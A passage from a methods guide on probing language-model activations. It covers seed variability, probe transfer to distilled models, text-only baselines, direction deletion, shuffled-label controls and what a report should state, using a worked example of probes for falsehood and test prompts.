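Retraining a model is often too expensive. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training its model suite with 25 random seeds would cost about 10 million US dollars, so its developers trained one copy of each model. A researcher with a single model can still run the random-transformation control, retrain the probes on other samples and reword the prompts, but the conclusion should then be limited to that network.

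Smaller models with many seeds can show how much a measurement varies between runs, but they are an imperfect substitute. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different seeds diverge partway through training, and that only the larger models slowly converge again. A small model may also have no usable representation of tests, so the researcher should check the accuracy of both probes before computing their correlation.

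Models derived from the same base model are another partial substitute. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. After one kind of further training, 38 directions built from unrelated labels turned by similar amounts. These results support reusing a probe on a successor, but not a claim about retraining, because the successors start from the base model's weights.

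### Testing claims about the world and about use

To claim that the probes detect falsehood and tests, the researcher needs labels from outside the model and prompts that vary the two properties separately. The probes should also beat a classifier that sees only the text, since a test probe might just be detecting words such as "question 4". When alarming words appeared in both safe and unsafe requests, Tsatsos's probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. That margin of 0.15 to 0.20 became 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other sources. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful.

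Checking a claim that the model uses information requires an intervention, such as removing the information about tests and seeing whether the model's answers to true-or-false questions change. The common method is to delete the probe's direction from the activations, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place. After the deletion, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the size of the deletion's effect did not show whether the model needed the information.

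Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction and repeated this until no linear probe did better than chance or the number of removed directions reached its limit. As a control, Jiang removed random subspaces of the same size. In small models that kept track of a running parity or a sequence of permutations, deleting one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. The repeated procedure eliminated 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 3.9%. The single deletion alone would have wrongly suggested that the models hardly used the information.

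In one training run, removing 23 directions reduced a newly trained probe to chance accuracy, but the model still solved its task, so it evidently did not need the linearly readable information at that layer. Some of the information could have remained in nonlinear form, and in pretrained models only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe to chance. The deletion also relies on right angles, which stretching the activation space can change, so where such stretching is possible, it should be repeated on whitened activations.

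### Common errors and how they show

- **Comparing neuron numbers across seeds.** Reordering the neurons of one network, with their weights, makes the match disappear without changing any output. Looking for the right order may not help either, as the Pythia-160M comparison by Nelson and colleagues showed.
- **Standardising without saying so.** The published weights do not reproduce the probe's scores on the raw activations. Tsatsos divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to convert it back. This can produce a direction along which the activations barely vary. In one of Jiang's models, the converted direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the tiny effect of deleting it was uninformative.
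- **Reading one vector and changing another.** Multiplying the saved last-layer vector by the unembeddings does not give the model's logits. Some software returns the last layer after normalisation and all earlier layers before it. For Mamba, an architecture that processes text recurrently, Jiang found that one of the returned vectors was a block early and differed from the right one by 31% in the middle of the network.
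- **Ignoring the probe's restrictions.** A probe trained on transformed activations gives different scores although all logits agree. A penalty on the squared weights causes this, and so does a limit on how many coordinates a probe may use. Lee and Kondor prove that the only finite-dimensional linear families of probes that survive every invertible linear map and shift are polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the simplest useful case.
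- **Reading a negative result as absence.** A richer probe succeeds where the first one failed. On a task about agreement between words, Lee and Kondor found that probes with products of two linear terms beat linear probes by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUROC. The linear result alone would have made the information look weaker than it was.

### Shuffled-target controls

High scores for nonsense targets are harder to notice because the score for the real target looks fine on its own. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested property inference, which uses a word's embedding to predict features that people associate with the word, such as "has fur". They repeated the procedure with shuffled features and with random noise. They also mapped each set of features to itself to find the highest score the method could reach.

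| Feature set | Real features | Ceiling | Shuffled features | Ceiling when shuffled | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but by their own figures the shuffled scores are only 33% to 41% as high. The control shows that 0 is the wrong baseline, but it doesn't show that the real scores are meaningless. In another test, they replaced the words' true categories with random ones, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The score is therefore poor evidence that embeddings encode categories in particular, though the features may include too few categories to affect the score much.

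The shuffle should preserve any pattern that a probe could exploit without learning the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a fixed random label and measured selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether a model will solve a task. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so it shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. In the worked claim, the researcher would shuffle the test labels separately among true and false statements, which preserves the link between those labels and truth.

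A randomized control needs more than one random draw. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), disabling one random set of attention heads as a control gave a value of 36%, but eight further draws averaged 8%.

Selectivity has limits too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random word labels create an artificial task that a probe solves best by memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the representations came from a random model. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity, which subtracts it, does not isolate what the representation contributes. A probe should at least beat its accuracy on random labels, but the margin does not measure how much the network has learned.

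### What a report should state

The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a claim about a representation, with entries for the worked example.

| Item | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Scope | This network only |
| Exact vector | Last layer, after the final gains; also the token position and any standardisation |
| Transformations left open | Invertible linear maps and shifts |
| Measurement | Correlation of the two probes' scores |
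| Invariance check | Same value in three random rescalings; largest change in any logit; numerical precision |
| Prompts | How many, from where, and the share of false statements among tests and ordinary prompts |
| Probes | Training data, loss, penalty and accuracy on new prompts |
| Result | 0.45 with the original probes, 0 after retraining without a penalty on balanced prompts |
| Baselines | Range over many shuffles; accuracy of a text-only classifier |
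| Seeds | One model, so any interval covers the prompts but not retraining |
| Interventions | None |

With those entries, the researcher could write: "On balanced prompts, linear probes can read falsehood and test status separately from the last layer of this network. We have not tested other training runs or whether the model uses either property."
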